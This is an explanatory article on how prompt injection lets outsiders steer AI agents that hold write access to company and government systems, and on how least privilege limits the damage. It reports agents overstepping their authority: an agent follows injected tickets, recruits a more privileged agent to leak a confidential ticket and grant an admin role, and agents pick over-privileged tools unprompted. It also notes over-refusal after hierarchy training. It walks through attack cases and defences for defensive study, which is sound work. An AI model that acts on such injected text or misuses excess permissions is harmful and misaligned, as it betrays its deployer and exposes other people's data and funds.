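# Prompt injection and privilege escalation in AI agents with access to company and government systems

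## How agents are connected to an organisation's systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act on other systems as well as write text. For example, a chatbot can explain a company's password policy, while an agent can also look up an account and reset its password. Companies and public bodies have begun to use agents to sort email, work through support tickets, update records and write code. To let the agents do this work, they give them credentials to internal systems, much as they would a new employee.

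Some of the text an agent reads comes from people outside the organisation. In a prompt injection, the agent follows an instruction contained in text from a source that has no authority over it. If the agent can change accounts or records, the author of that text may be able to use permissions they were never granted. Security engineers call this privilege escalation. The amount of harm depends largely on how the organisation has connected the agent to its systems.

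As a hypothetical example, an ordinary service-desk agent reads incoming tickets and can reset passwords, change which groups an account belongs to and edit records. One copy runs at an insurance company and the other at a public benefits agency.

### The loop

The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles the model's input, runs its tool calls and enforces its permissions.

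The harness first builds one long input. The input starts with the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions of the deployer, the organisation that runs the agent on its own systems (as opposed to the vendor that supplies it). These instructions set out the desk's rules and list the available tools. The user's request follows, which here is an order from the desk's manager to handle the next ticket in the queue. The ticket itself is then added as retrieved content. From this input, the model produces a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and the values to give it. In this case, the call looks up the employee's account. The harness checks that the agent may use the tool, runs the lookup and adds the result to the input. The model uses the result to produce another tool call, this time to reset the password. The harness runs the reset and adds the confirmation,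 and the model writes a reply to the employee. The loop ends because the reply contains no further tool call.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cycle, in which agents repeatedly observe their environment, decide what to do next and do it.

Everything the model works from arrives through that single input. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, notes that tool results typically go back into it without any explicit marking of how far to trust them. In principle, sources are ranked by authority, and Chu gives the typical order as developer, operator, user and, last, environment, which covers whatever the agent retrieves. The employee's ticket therefore has the least authority. But it is also a reasonable request, and a service desk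 that ignored such requests would be useless. The agent has to judge the request by the desk's rules without treating the ticket's wording as an order, and the distinction is subtle.

A tool call turns the model's text into action, and Chu warns that the effects may be irreversible. The call changes nothing in the outside world until the harness runs it and the target system accepts it. An organisation can therefore refuse an action in the harness or in the target system, without relying on the model's judgement.

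### Connectors and access tokens

An agent reaches a ticket queue or a staff directory through a connector, which is software that offers one system's functions as tools the model can call. Connectors are commonly built with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard introduced in late 2024 for communication between agents and the services they use. Stack Overflow's *Is that allowed?* (2026) compares an MCP server to a REST API, a common type of web interface that lets one program call another. A client on the agent's side sends requests to the server, which sits between the client and the internal system.

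The server needs a way to decide which requests to honour, so the client usually attaches an access token to each one. The token is a string of characters, and any program that holds it can use it. The July 2026 edition of the protocol's rules, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), builds on OAuth, a family of standards that websites have long used to let one service act for a person at another. For an agent that works for a user, the process runs roughly as follows.

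1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and the refusal tells the client where to find the authorization server, the system that issues tokens. It should also list the permissions that the request needs.
2. The client opens a browser window at the authorization server, where the user approves the access.
3. The authorization server issues a token for that one MCP server.
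4. The client attaches the token to every later request, and the MCP server checks each time that the token is valid and meant for it.

Under the protocol, a server must accept only tokens meant for its own resources and must not pass other tokens along. A leaked token for the ticket queue should therefore not work on the payroll server.

A token's scopes, which are labels such as "files:read" and "files:write", determine what it permits. An agent whose token has only "files:read" can open a file, but when it tries to save one, the server returns an error that names the missing scope. The client can then ask for a new token. According to the Model Context Protocol, it should request the old scopes along with the new one, so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. As a result, the agent's permissions tend to accumulate over a long and varied job.

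Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, including in its draft edition, and the token procedure covers only connections over HTTP, the protocol of the web. When the client and server run on the same machine and exchange text directly, the server should take its credentials "from the environment", which in practice means from the settings under which it runs. Whoever creates those credentials decides how much access they give and how long they last.

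The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body concerned with open standards for agents, expects many large organisations to connect MCP to the identity systems they already run for staff. It also points out that agents may keep working long after the user's original request. This makes refresh tokens more important. A refresh token is a credential that the client can exchange for new access tokens without the user approving each one, so the agent can keep its access while the job continues.

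### Whose permissions the agent uses

A token also determines whose permissions apply to a request. With a delegated identity, the agent acts with the permissions of the user it is serving. If a claims handler at the insurer asks the agent for a file she is not allowed to open, the request fails, as it would if she tried to open it herself. With a service identity, the agent has its own account, with the same permissions no matter who is asking. The Model Context Protocol supports both, and distinguishes clients that act on behalf of a user from clients that act on their own behalf.

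Delegation caps the agent's permissions at those of the user, which seems safer, but it requires a suitable user, and a service desk often has none. An employee who cannot sign in has no working session from which to delegate, and even with one she would have no right to reset other people's passwords or move accounts between groups, which is the desk's job. The agent could borrow a technician's permissions, but then a technician would have to be present to start the work, and the agent was meant to clear the queue without one. Both copies of the service-desk agent therefore run under a service identity with the desk's permissions, which stay the same whether a ticket comes from the head of finance or a stranger.

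### Read access, write access and least privilege

Read access is the ability to retrieve data without changing it. Write access is the ability to create, change or delete data, accounts, code or settings. The service-desk agent has some of each.

| Permission | Type | At the insurance company | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read incoming tickets | Read | Tickets from staff and from outsiders such as brokers | Tickets from staff and from members of the public |
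| Reset passwords | Write | Employee accounts | Employee and caseworker accounts |
| Change group membership | Write | Groups that control access to claims and payment systems | Groups that control access to case and payment systems |
| Edit records | Write | Policyholder records | Claimant records |

Organisations commonly give permissions to groups and then put people in them. For example, membership of the payments group might let an account release payments. An agent that can change group membership, as in the third row, can therefore control who has access to the payment system even if the agent has no access itself.

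Least privilege is the principle that a person or program should hold only the permissions its task requires. The Model Context Protocol recommends that clients follow this principle by requesting only the scopes they need for their intended operations. *Beyond Generation* (2026), from NASCIO, the association of US state chief information officers, recommends that state governments give agents the minimum permissions for each tool or task, such as read-only access. It also recommends credentials that expire quickly and belong to a specific user or session, and human approval before an agent deletes data or transfers funds. NASCIO adapted these recommendations from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guides to software security.

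Under least privilege, an agent's "task" can mean its whole job or a single ticket. Over a week the service-desk agent will need every permission in the table, so an administrator who asks what the agent needs will reasonably grant them all. But the ticket from the employee back from leave needs only a lookup and one password reset. While the agent handles that ticket, the power to edit policyholder records is an excess permission, one that the current task does not need. A fixed service account can meet the looser standard of least privilege for the whole job, but not for each ticket, because its permissions don't change between tickets.

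### How widely organisations use such agents

The best recent figures for companies come from an online survey that the consultancy McKinsey ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026, which received 1,719 responses. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 per cent of respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 per cent. The survey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which is close to the sense used here. The figures do not show how many of these agents have write access.

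Survey respondents reported scaling agents in IT, where a service desk would normally sit, more often than in any other function, but only 12 per cent of all respondents did so, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, which covers the same survey. A company that has moved past the pilot stage with agents has often done so in another function.

McKinsey's respondents probably work at firms that are keener to adopt AI than average. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used a US Census Bureau survey to which about 117,000 of some 1.2 million sampled businesses responded, and estimated that roughly 18 per cent of firms used AI of any kind as of April 2026. That is lower than McKinsey's figure for agents alone at big companies. The gap arises because most firms are small and because, as the UK's statistics office, the ONS, observes,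 estimates run higher when a survey asks senior executives whether their firm uses any AI at all. McKinsey's 40 per cent therefore best describes large companies interested in AI, which also have the most internal systems to connect.

Fewer figures are available for government. In March 2026, NASCIO reported that eight US states had some agentic tools in production, based on a survey of its members, who include most state and territorial chief information officers. The report's author, Amy Glasscock, declined to tell StateScoop which states they were, and said, "I think it is still really new."

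Some public-sector projects are similar to service-desk work. The Texas Department of Transportation is piloting an agent in its complaint management system to help assign cases and balance workloads, and Alaska is considering one that would complete multi-step government transactions for residents. NASCIO sorts such uses into five phases. In the third, an agent files a help ticket or pre-fills a form, and a person reviews or approves the work. In the fourth, it carries out a whole process across several systems, such as onboarding a new employee, and people handle the exceptions. An agent that resets passwords and changes group membership unaided is closer to the fourth phase than the third.

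Federal agencies publish more, but their inventories do not distinguish agents from other uses of AI. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI across 41 agencies in 2025, 69 per cent more than the year before. The Social Security Administration, the nearest federal counterpart to the benefits agency in the example, reported 17 uses that supported service delivery and benefits processing, 52 per cent of its total. Across government, nearly 60 per cent of the uses with a reported stage of deployment were in a pilot or at an earlier stage.

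## Why agents follow instructions hidden in the content they read

Text becomes a prompt injection when an agent follows it as an instruction even though its source has no authority over the agent. An employee decides what problem she reports to the service desk, and a broker decides what goes in his email, but neither decides which accounts join the payments group. Similarly, whoever writes a web page decides what appears on it, but not what an agent does after reading it.

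Authority in this sense always concerns a particular decision. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, classes outside content as an injection when it is an attempt to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), a classification of injection attacks, points out that a system's policy can label a source as trusted without authorising every instruction in it, because any authority the source has is limited to the user's task. For example, the insurer may trust its own staff directory, but an order in a directory entry to reset someone's password has no more authority than the same order in a stranger's email.

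### Direct and indirect injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that instructions inside a text could stop GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, from translating it. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack the next day. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) traced the fault to the way developers built software on the model. They wrote their instructions, added someone else's text to the end and sent the result as a single string. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to issue threats.

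These were direct injections, in which the user types the injected text into the application. In an indirect injection, a third party places the text in content that the application retrieves. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced this form and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot. When a user opened the chatbot beside a web page, text on the page that was invisible to human readers affected the chatbot's behaviour. Greshake and colleagues compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code, and warned that models connected to an organisation's infrastructure could give attackers unauthorised privileges.

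In 2023 that warning was mostly about future systems, such as the service-desk agent. Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) note in *AGENTSYS* that the person who sets off the attack may be innocent, since she only asks the agent to fetch something. Some writers now use "prompt injection" only for the indirect form. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, for instance, defines it as an attack by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

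### Jailbreaks, SQL injection and false information

In a jailbreak, someone tries to bypass the safety behaviour a developer trained into a model, perhaps to make it write spam. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes prompt injection as an attack on the application built on the model. The difference matters because an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. Resetting passwords is routine work for a service desk, but a reset is wrong if someone without the authority ordered it. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may therefore still carry out an unauthorised reset.

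The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an old attack on websites that use databases. A careless website builds a database command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed as a username. If the visitor typed part of a command, the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, not by getting better at recognising malicious queries. In a parameterised query, the program sets the structure of the command first and supplies the username separately, so the database never reads the username as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) groups both attacks with buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into the memory that controls a program.

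However, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce a boundary between them, but a language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far. Developers who think of prompt injection as SQL injection may look for an equivalent of the parameterised query and trust it too much.

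Ordinary false information is harder to separate from prompt injection. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The user has told it to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, which lists $899.99, but the buyer submits evidence for $1,074.99. The buyer has no authority over the amount, so a claim meant to change it is an injection. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason for wanting a refund, a false reason would be misinformation, because the buyer is the proper source for that answer. The agent would then need independent evidence to catch the lie.

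### Runbooks, altered tasks and interested suppliers

A runbook is a document that lists the steps of a routine technical procedure. If the deployer tells the service-desk agent to onboard new employees by following the runbook, the agent should follow the instructions it finds there, even though they are in retrieved content. This is not prompt injection, because the deployer has authorized the agent to follow the runbook for onboarding. A step that added an outsider's account to the payments group would exceed that authorization, even if it appeared between two legitimate steps.

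Models handle this kind of limited delegation badly. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tested a method of marking text as data, and the only attacks that still worked were those in which the developer had explicitly asked the model to use the data as instructions. The model then followed the steps as if they had the developer's full authority. When the developer also banned a particular output that the procedure would generate, the model behaved inconsistently, splitting four to two across six nearly identical versions of one test. Anyone who can edit the runbook may therefore gain much of the deployer's control over the agent.

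Other attacks give no order. In most benchmarks for indirect injection, the attacker plants a new task for the agent, but Zhang and colleagues built 90 cases of what they call task tampering, in which the attacker corrupts the task already under way. The attacker is an ordinary participant, such as a vendor or a buyer, who can write only where that role normally writes. For each case, they wrote attacks that sought the same harmful result in different ways. In the refund dispute, the buyer might just demand the higher sum, but might also cite a false refund policy, warn of a consequence that won't happen or misstate the total the platform has authorised.

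Across five undefended models, direct demands succeeded less often on average than invented rules, invented limits on what the system could do, or false statements about the current situation. A defence that detects and removes injected text cut the success rate of direct demands to 2.4 per cent, but false statements about the current situation still succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time. Policies restricting the agent's tool calls barely helped, because a tampered refund uses the same tool as a correct one.

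The definition should be slightly wider to cover these cases. The agent does not follow an instruction in the usual sense, but it lets the buyer set the refund, which only the user had the authority to do. Similarly, a service desk that guarded only against instructions would have no defense against a ticket that falsely reports a manager's approval. However, Zhang and colleagues made the boundary unusually clear by having each user name the source that settles the decision, which few real requests do.

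Text from a supplier with its own interests poses a different problem, because much of it may be true. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines a supplier that controls only the content about its own product. The supplier gains no permissions, changes no facts about the product and knows nothing about the user. Its text tells the agent to keep the product in view, connect it to what the agent already knows about the user and offer help with the next step. With GPT-5 as the assistant, simulated users chose the supplier's product more often in every setting, by an average of 34 to 77 percentage points depending on the environment. The simulated users were all language models, so the effect on human buyers remains unknown.

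A supplier may describe its product, even flatteringly, and the user still makes the choice. According to Wang and colleagues, the supplier may not direct the user's agent, because permission to publish content about a product does not include authority over how someone else's agent presents it. This limit is less clear for a connector's supplier, whose tool descriptions have to specify when the model should use each tool, so the deployer must decide how much influence to allow.

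### The argument that no complete fix exists

The argument that prompt injection cannot be completely fixed has three premises. A model receives all its input as one stream of tokens, nothing in the stream reliably marks who has authority, and a useful agent must let what it reads affect what it does. If all three hold, an outsider will always be able to write some text that wrongly changes the agent's actions.

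Models handle instructions and content as a single stream because of how they work. A model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that a given token gets the same numbers whether it comes from the developer's instructions or from an outsider, so the word "reset" in a ticket starts out identical to "reset" in the system prompt. Both then pass through the same calculations, and the calculation that produces a tool call draws on both.

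Harnesses label parts of the input as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and models learn to give these labels weight. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that because training teaches models to trust privileged labels, content wrongly given a privileged label gains influence. Models can also give labels too little weight. According to a summary by Willison (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models can rely more on a text's style than on its label.

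Pant and colleagues express the difficulty as a formula. Suppose an ideal observer sees the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must guess whether the text was trusted or untrusted, with each equally likely beforehand. The lowest possible error rate is

P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even the ideal observer would be wrong 1 per cent of the time. The error disappears only when there is no overlap at all.

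Trusted and untrusted text are certain to overlap in the initial numbers, because they use the same vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that they also overlap in the later representations, which take context into account and lead to the tool call. They combine this overlap with the observation that finite training cannot cover the unlimited ways of encoding the same content, and conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee perfect prevention. A particular model could still fail very rarely, since the theorem only rules out a guarantee. The theorem also does not apply to designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or in which a program outside the model authorises the tool calls.

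Even if the labels were perfect, the agent would still need to act on what it reads. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and states that the department head has approved it. The agent knows that the claim comes from an email, but not whether it is true. If the agent ignores all such claims, it will refuse refunds that the department head did approve.

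The proof compares two situations that look the same to the agent, one with a real approval and one with an invented approval. The agent must therefore act with the same probability, p, in both. It carries out the attack with probability p and blocks the honest request with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so the agent can lower one only by raising the other.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their theorem does not establish whether such pairs exist in a given deployment, and this is the weak point. An agent can tell the two situations apart if it can look up the approval in the finance system, ask the user, or check a cryptographic proof of who sent the email. They reply that each check covers only some claims, while an attacker can invent new contexts without limit. This seems right for a general assistant that reads all of someone's email, but it is less convincing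 for a service desk that handles a dozen kinds of request, where the deployer could require a record for each kind of approval.

### Training, separate channels and better models

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to rank the authority of instructions by their source, from system messages down to tool output. The model should follow lower-ranked instructions that fit with higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict. To teach it to follow compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as though it had never seen the lower-ranked one. The training made GPT-3.5 more resistant to attacks, including kinds absent from the training data, but the model sometimes refused harmless requests. The researchers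 assumed that every instruction in web pages and tool results conflicted with higher-ranked ones. That assumption suits search results, but it would make a runbook useless, because an agent has to follow a runbook's instructions to use it.

OpenAI has since refined the method, and its *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the current order of priority as system, developer, user and tool. The accompanying paper, *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), explains that the training is hard because complicated instructions can make a model fail and refusing too much can earn it a good score. The training tasks are therefore simple enough for a short program to grade. Training raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 0.83 to 0.95 on one internal test of conflicts between developer and user instructions, but its score on conflicts between system and developer instructions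 stayed at 0.86.

Ranking instructions helps when two of them conflict. A false report that a manager has approved a request doesn't conflict with the desk's rules, because it appears to satisfy them. The ranking alone therefore gives the agent no reason to reject it.

Another response is to give data its own channel. Willison suggested in 2022 that developers should be able to send instructions and data as separate parameters. One version of GPT-3 already had separate fields for the two, but injections in the input field still worked. By April 2023, Willison considered the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models. Researchers have kept trying to separate instructions from data. Wen and colleagues describe two methods, StruQ and SecAlign, that train a model to follow only what appears in the instruction slot. Semantic Overlays attaches its marks outside the token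 stream.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how well this separation works when the content claims authority. They wrote pairs of work emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed that the organisation had already authorised the user's assistant to reply. The user had asked only for a summary, so the assistant should have sent nothing. Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54 per cent of the emails that claimed authority. A SecAlign version of the same model, with extra training against injection, replied to 88 per cent. Two programs for detecting injections did about as well as chance at telling the paired emails apart. Neither model sent anything when faced with 4,300 injections of a more conventional kind. The result covers one model and one training method, but it shows that a model can resist familiar attacks and still act on a believable claim of authority.

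The models' steady improvement is the best reason for optimism. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported in July 2026 that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's model in 129 browser scenarios with its protective software switched on, and that 3.7 per cent succeeded without it. The impossibility arguments rule out a guarantee that no attack will succeed, but they are compatible with rates this low. A very low rate may be good enough for an agent that drafts replies for a person to check. It is less reassuring for an agent that can change who has access to the payment system, because an attacker can keep sending tickets and a single success could be serious.

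### What official bodies and laboratories now say

David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, wrote that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" the way SQL injection can be. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. He advises organisations to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks, to beware of products that claim to stop them, and to consider whether a language model suits a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

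*SoK* (2026), a survey of injection techniques, reports that OWASP has put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for applications built on language models in every edition since 2023. The survey also finds broad agreement among researchers that prompt injection is in practice "not solvable, only containable".

OpenAI takes a similar view. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), about its web browser, it compares prompt injection to scams and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though it expects the risk to keep falling. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it adds that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into breaking the rules. Detecting such an attack can be as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore recommends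 limits like those an employer would place on a human customer service worker, such as a cap on refunds.

Anthropic has become more confident in its defences. In November 2025, it wrote that no browser agent was immune and that a 1 per cent success rate was still a meaningful risk. In August 2026, it made auto mode, which blocks actions it classes as dangerous, the default for most plans of its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside evaluator had made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in that mode, and none succeeded. Willison reported that Cat Wu of Anthropic said, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu's claim is about a model with protective software around it, so it does not contradict the NCSC's doubts about what a model can guarantee by itself.

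Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got Claude Code to run malicious code in auto mode, by his count 80 per cent of the time. After a reader objected to calling the attack prompt injection, Willison agreed that it was not a classic case, because the agent had not followed a malicious instruction from the website. The attack worked through files the agent had downloaded, so even a model that never followed instructions in outside text could have run the malicious code.

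## How excessive permissions turn injected text into write access

An injected instruction can do no more than the agent's permissions allow. Programmers knew this kind of problem long before language models. The NCSC's David C calls it the confused deputy, a name that comes from an accident in the late 1970s. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the accident, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers to many customers at once.

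### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare's customers could run its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive the debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics about customers' use of the programming language to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file there. The same directory held the billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the debugging output replaced the bills.

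The customer had no permission to write to the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permission. Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each". It should have used its own authority to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but its request to open a file did not indicate which one applied. Checking the compiler's identity cannot catch this error, because the request does come from the compiler.

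Hardy considered several repairs to the compiler and found a problem with each. It could refuse to write to other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write to its own directory, but someone might have legitimate access to a file in it. It could refuse to write to any file with the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and Tymshare would have to change the compiler whenever it added a new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when the programmers wrote it, but in Hardy's view it became wrong when Tymshare, for an unrelated purpose, gave the compiler the licence.

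Tymshare then let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using. This would have protected the bills, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference to a file that also carries the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer without access to the bills could not give the compiler a capability for them.

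### From the compiler to the agent

The service-desk agent is in much the same position as the compiler, since it holds the desk's permissions and reads requests from people who lack them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how this can go wrong when several agents work together. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains an instruction to make a payment. The agent passes the instruction to a second agent that handles finance, without saying that the user only asked for a summary. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can confirm who called it, but it can't detect that a stranger's email started the process.

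The paper lists three differences from Hardy's case. The compiler followed fixed code, while a model's decisions depend on its input and can vary between runs. The authority passes through a longer chain of people, agents and services. And the attacker's request arrives inside a document or email, where nobody expects a command.

Injected text can also give an attacker more choice than Tymshare's customer had. The customer could choose which file the compiler wrote to, but the compiler would only write debugging output there. Injected text can affect both which tool the agent calls and the values it supplies. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) therefore assumes that an attacker whose text has taken over an undefended agent can use all its tools.

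The attacker may be the person who gave the agent its task or someone else. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack as one in which the agent is allowed to access a resource but the user who gave it the task is not. For example, an employee with no access to the HR database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) instead describes an attacker who manipulates the agent through injected content, so the user may be innocent. A delegated identity, which limits the agent to the user's permissions, stops the employee from getting the salaries. It offers less protection to an innocent user, because the attacker can still use that user's permissions.

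Misuse of an agent's excessive permissions may be hard to find afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber security agencies from five countries co-wrote, gives the example of an agent that approves purchases and has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the audit log as a trusted agent's normal activity, which delays detection.

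### Counting what an injected instruction can use

The possible damage depends on three sets of permissions: those the agent holds (A), those held by the user who asked for the work (U), and those the task needs (T). A permission here means one operation on one resource, such as adding members to the claims group. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) uses the same unit.

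Suppose a technician at the insurer asks the service-desk agent to update an employee's account for her transfer from claims to reporting. The agent has to remove the account from one group and add it to another. The agent has 40 write permissions covering passwords, groups and policyholder records. The technician has 12 of them, and the transfer needs 2 of those 12. The ticket includes an email from an outside broker, and the agent follows an instruction injected into that email.

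| How the agent gets its permissions | What the instruction can draw on | Write permissions | Of which excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service identity | A | 40 | 38 |
| Delegated identity | A ∩ U (held by both agent and technician) | 12 | 10 |
| Task-scoped permission | A ∩ U ∩ T (also needed for the transfer) | 2 | 0 |

If the agent uses a service identity, the broker can use anything in A, which might include adding an account to the payments group. If the agent uses a delegated identity, that attempt fails because the technician cannot change the payments group. But the broker can still use ten permissions that have nothing to do with the transfer, perhaps to reset a colleague's password. If the agent has permission only for the task, both attacks fail.

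The agent can still do harm with the two remaining permissions. It might add the wrong person to the reporting group, as the buyer in Zhang and colleagues' refund dispute could change the amount of an otherwise legitimate refund. When the agent clears the queue overnight, no technician is present, so there is no U to check. The deployer then has to choose between giving the agent all 40 permissions and limiting it to the two in A ∩ T.

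The result also depends on how finely the target system divides its permissions. If the only permission for changing groups covers every group, an agent scoped to the transfer must have that permission and can still change the payments group. T is small in practice only if the permission specifies the group, and ideally the account as well.

*Ajar* (2026), a test of how much unneeded privilege a defence leaves available, weights each excess action by its harm, which the counts do not measure. A reversible action has a weight of 1 if it affects only the user's own material, such as writing a draft, and 3 if it affects someone else. An irreversible action has a weight of 9 if it affects only the user, and 27 if it affects someone else or moves money. By these weights, one excess payment is as bad as nine reversible changes to other people's records. The exact ratios are a matter of judgement,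 but an administrator who removed 30 minor permissions and left the power to release payments would have reduced the potential damage by less than the count suggests.

### Why organisations grant all forty

Fixed permissions that cover the desk's whole job will be too broad for any single ticket. Parkinson and colleagues describe a real case with similar numbers. A coding assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues of one software project on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. One common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every project the user can access. A narrower token would be enough for the summary, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires changing code, and then to work on a different project.

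The administrator also has an incentive to grant the agent more access than it needs. If the agent lacks a permission, a ticket fails and someone complains the same day, whereas an unnecessary permission causes no trouble until an attacker uses it. The purchasing agent in the Australian Signals Directorate's example had broad access because the organisation wanted "to reduce friction", and the organisation reviewed that access only when it first deployed the agent.

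The agent could start with few permissions and ask a person to approve each addition. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of such requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, but someone who approves nearly everything may well approve a request that an attacker caused.

An agent can also end up with excessive permissions when several teams each grant reasonable ones. The HR team connects the staff directory, the finance team connects the payment system, and each grants what its own connector needs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the Model Context Protocol, points out that an attacker who manipulates the agent gains the combined abilities of all these tools. It adds that permissions build up over time, because new features request more scopes and nobody removes the old ones when a feature is retired.

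Excessive permissions predate AI agents. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand, and compared the permissions developers had granted with those the code needed. The average application had 683 permissions and needed 2.4. A few very large grants raise that average, often because a developer used a wildcard, a single entry that grants every permission matching a pattern. The median application, which better reflects ordinary practice, had 9 permissions and needed 1.

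Agents are more likely to use excess permissions than conventional programs, which leave most of them unused because the code never calls on them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents, over 30 per cent of the time, chose a more privileged tool even though a less privileged one would have worked. An agent may therefore use its excess permissions even when nobody is attacking it, which makes it harder to spot an attack by looking for unusual tool calls.

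### One agent recruits another

An organisation can divide the work between an agent with few permissions that reads incoming text and another with more permissions that makes the changes. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) warns that this apparent use of least privilege can recreate Hardy's problem if the reading agent passes untrusted text to the acting agent.

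Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this on Now Assist, the AI system of ServiceNow, whose software many organisations use to run their service desks. The Hacker News (2025) reported the finding in November. Agents in Now Assist can find one another and share work. By default, the platform puts agents deployed to the same channel in one team and lets them discover one another. Costello wrote that many administrators do not realise this.

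In the main test, Costello used an account that could create tickets but not read other people's. Costello put a prompt injection in a ticket, and an administrator asked an agent that only categorises tickets to process it. The agent recruited a second agent that can read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into Costello's own ticket, where the low-privileged account could read them. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

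A review of the categorising agent's own permissions would have found little risk. For an attacker, however, A includes the permissions of every agent that the categorising agent can recruit. Now Assist agents also work by delegation, running by default with the permissions of the user who started the interaction. In the test, that user was an administrator, so U ruled out almost nothing. If the platform had instead applied the permissions of the ticket's author, its access controls would have blocked access to the confidential ticket.

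In another test, Costello got the agents to give an administrator role to an account representing the attacker's. A real attacker would keep that access even after the agents could no longer be manipulated, until someone removed the role.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and updated its documentation. Costello agreed that this was "expected behavior" and found it alarming for that reason. The attacks worked only when the agents' tools ran without a person's approval. AppOmni, which sells a product that monitors such agents, demonstrated the attacks but did not report a real theft. Even so, ServiceNow's response leaves customers responsible for noticing and changing the settings that make the attacks possible.

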